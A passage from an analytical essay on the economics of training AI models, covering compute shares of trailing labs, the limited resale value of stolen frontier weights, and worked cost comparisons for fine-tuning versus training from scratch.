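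Someone who lacks these lessons can learn some of them elsewhere. Denain and Wu mention published papers, rumours, training on a leading model's outputs, and studying its behaviour for clues to how it was made. Just knowing that something is possible also helps. If these shortcuts saved a lot of experimentation, companies behind the frontier should be able to devote a larger share of their compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Excluding the final runs of its video models also lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 per cent, although this is an underestimate because the total still includes the research behind those models. Three companies are too few to show whether the shortcuts save much experimentation.

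### What frontier weights are worth to a rival

A rival who obtains a leading model's weights avoids the final training run and the experiments behind that model, but Banerjee doubts a thief could make much money from them. The original developer has more processors and lower costs, so a thief selling access to the same model probably couldn't match its price. If the stolen model was unreleased, the developer could release it and undercut the thief. He thinks another government might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but he is unsure the weights would be worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind.

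The lag between closed and open-weight models sets a rough upper limit on the value of having the weights early. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year. If having a leading model were worth $10 million a month to a rival, a lead of six and a half months would be worth $65 million, whether the developer had spent $100 million or $1 billion on training.

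This is a limit only if the open-weight model is a good substitute. Two models with the same index score can differ on a task the index doesn't cover. The lag is also measured from models that outsiders could test, so the weights of an unreleased model would give a longer lead. Banerjee thinks unreleased weights are the most valuable to steal if the model speeds up AI research. A country that was behind could use such a model to improve its own models, and the gains might last after the stolen model was out of date.

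The rival also needs hardware to use the weights on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Current levels of spending make that gap hard to close. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year.

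A company with little compute would gain the most from getting a model it couldn't have trained itself, but it would also be the least able to serve that model to many customers or train the next one. For a rival with the hardware, the training recipe is probably worth more than the weights, because the rival can use the recipe again.

### Three decisions

In the first example, a hospital wants discharge letters in its own format and has 10 million tokens of old letters and an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. It should fine-tune that model. One round of fine-tuning costs about a dollar in compute, and a hundred trial runs cost about $100. For a new model, the final training run alone would cost $190,000, and the model would first have to learn ordinary language from text the hospital doesn't have. Staff time for checking the letters will cost far more than the fine-tuning. Because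 fine-tuning is so cheap to repeat, the hospital should also replace the base model whenever a better one comes out.

The choice is harder for a publisher with 500 billion tokens in one language, because it depends on the model's size. The *ATLAS* formula predicts that a new model with 2 billion parameters would overtake an adapted one after about 206 billion tokens, so the publisher has enough text. Training this model on all 500 billion tokens would cost about $13,500. At 8 billion parameters, the crossover comes at about 508 billion tokens, so starting again has no clear advantage.

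But the formula assumes a base model like the one in *ATLAS*. If the publisher can start from something like Qwen3 and wants a model that reasons as well as writes, the Portuguese results favour adapting it. If it only wants to suggest the next word or correct spelling, a small new model with its own tokenizer may be better. As a pilot, the publisher could adapt a model with 0.5 billion parameters and train a new one of the same size, each on 100 billion tokens, for about $1,350 in total. According to the formula, the new model should overtake the adapted one at 84 billion tokens. If the adapted model is still clearly ahead after 100 billion, the formula doesn't hold for this base model and the publisher should adapt.

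Suppose a developer wants to replace a model's attention mechanism with a new design. Most of the old weights would be of little use with the new mechanism, so the developer would have to train from scratch. A final run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $225 million. The largest runs have probably already passed that scale, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The developer also has to find out whether the design works at that scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing five versions at 1 per cent of the final compute and the best two at 10 per cent would add 25 per cent to the cost of the final run, or about $56 million. If the new design needs a third less compute for the same ability, it saves $75 million on that run, about $19 million more than the tests cost,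 and it saves more on every later run. If none of the versions works, the developer loses the $56 million and still has the old design.

A company that plans many more runs can reasonably take that risk. An outsider with the old weights and enough money for one run probably shouldn't, because a failed test would use up money that could have gone into further training. The company can still use the old model to write training data and grade the new model's answers, and can keep selling access to the old model until the new one is ready.
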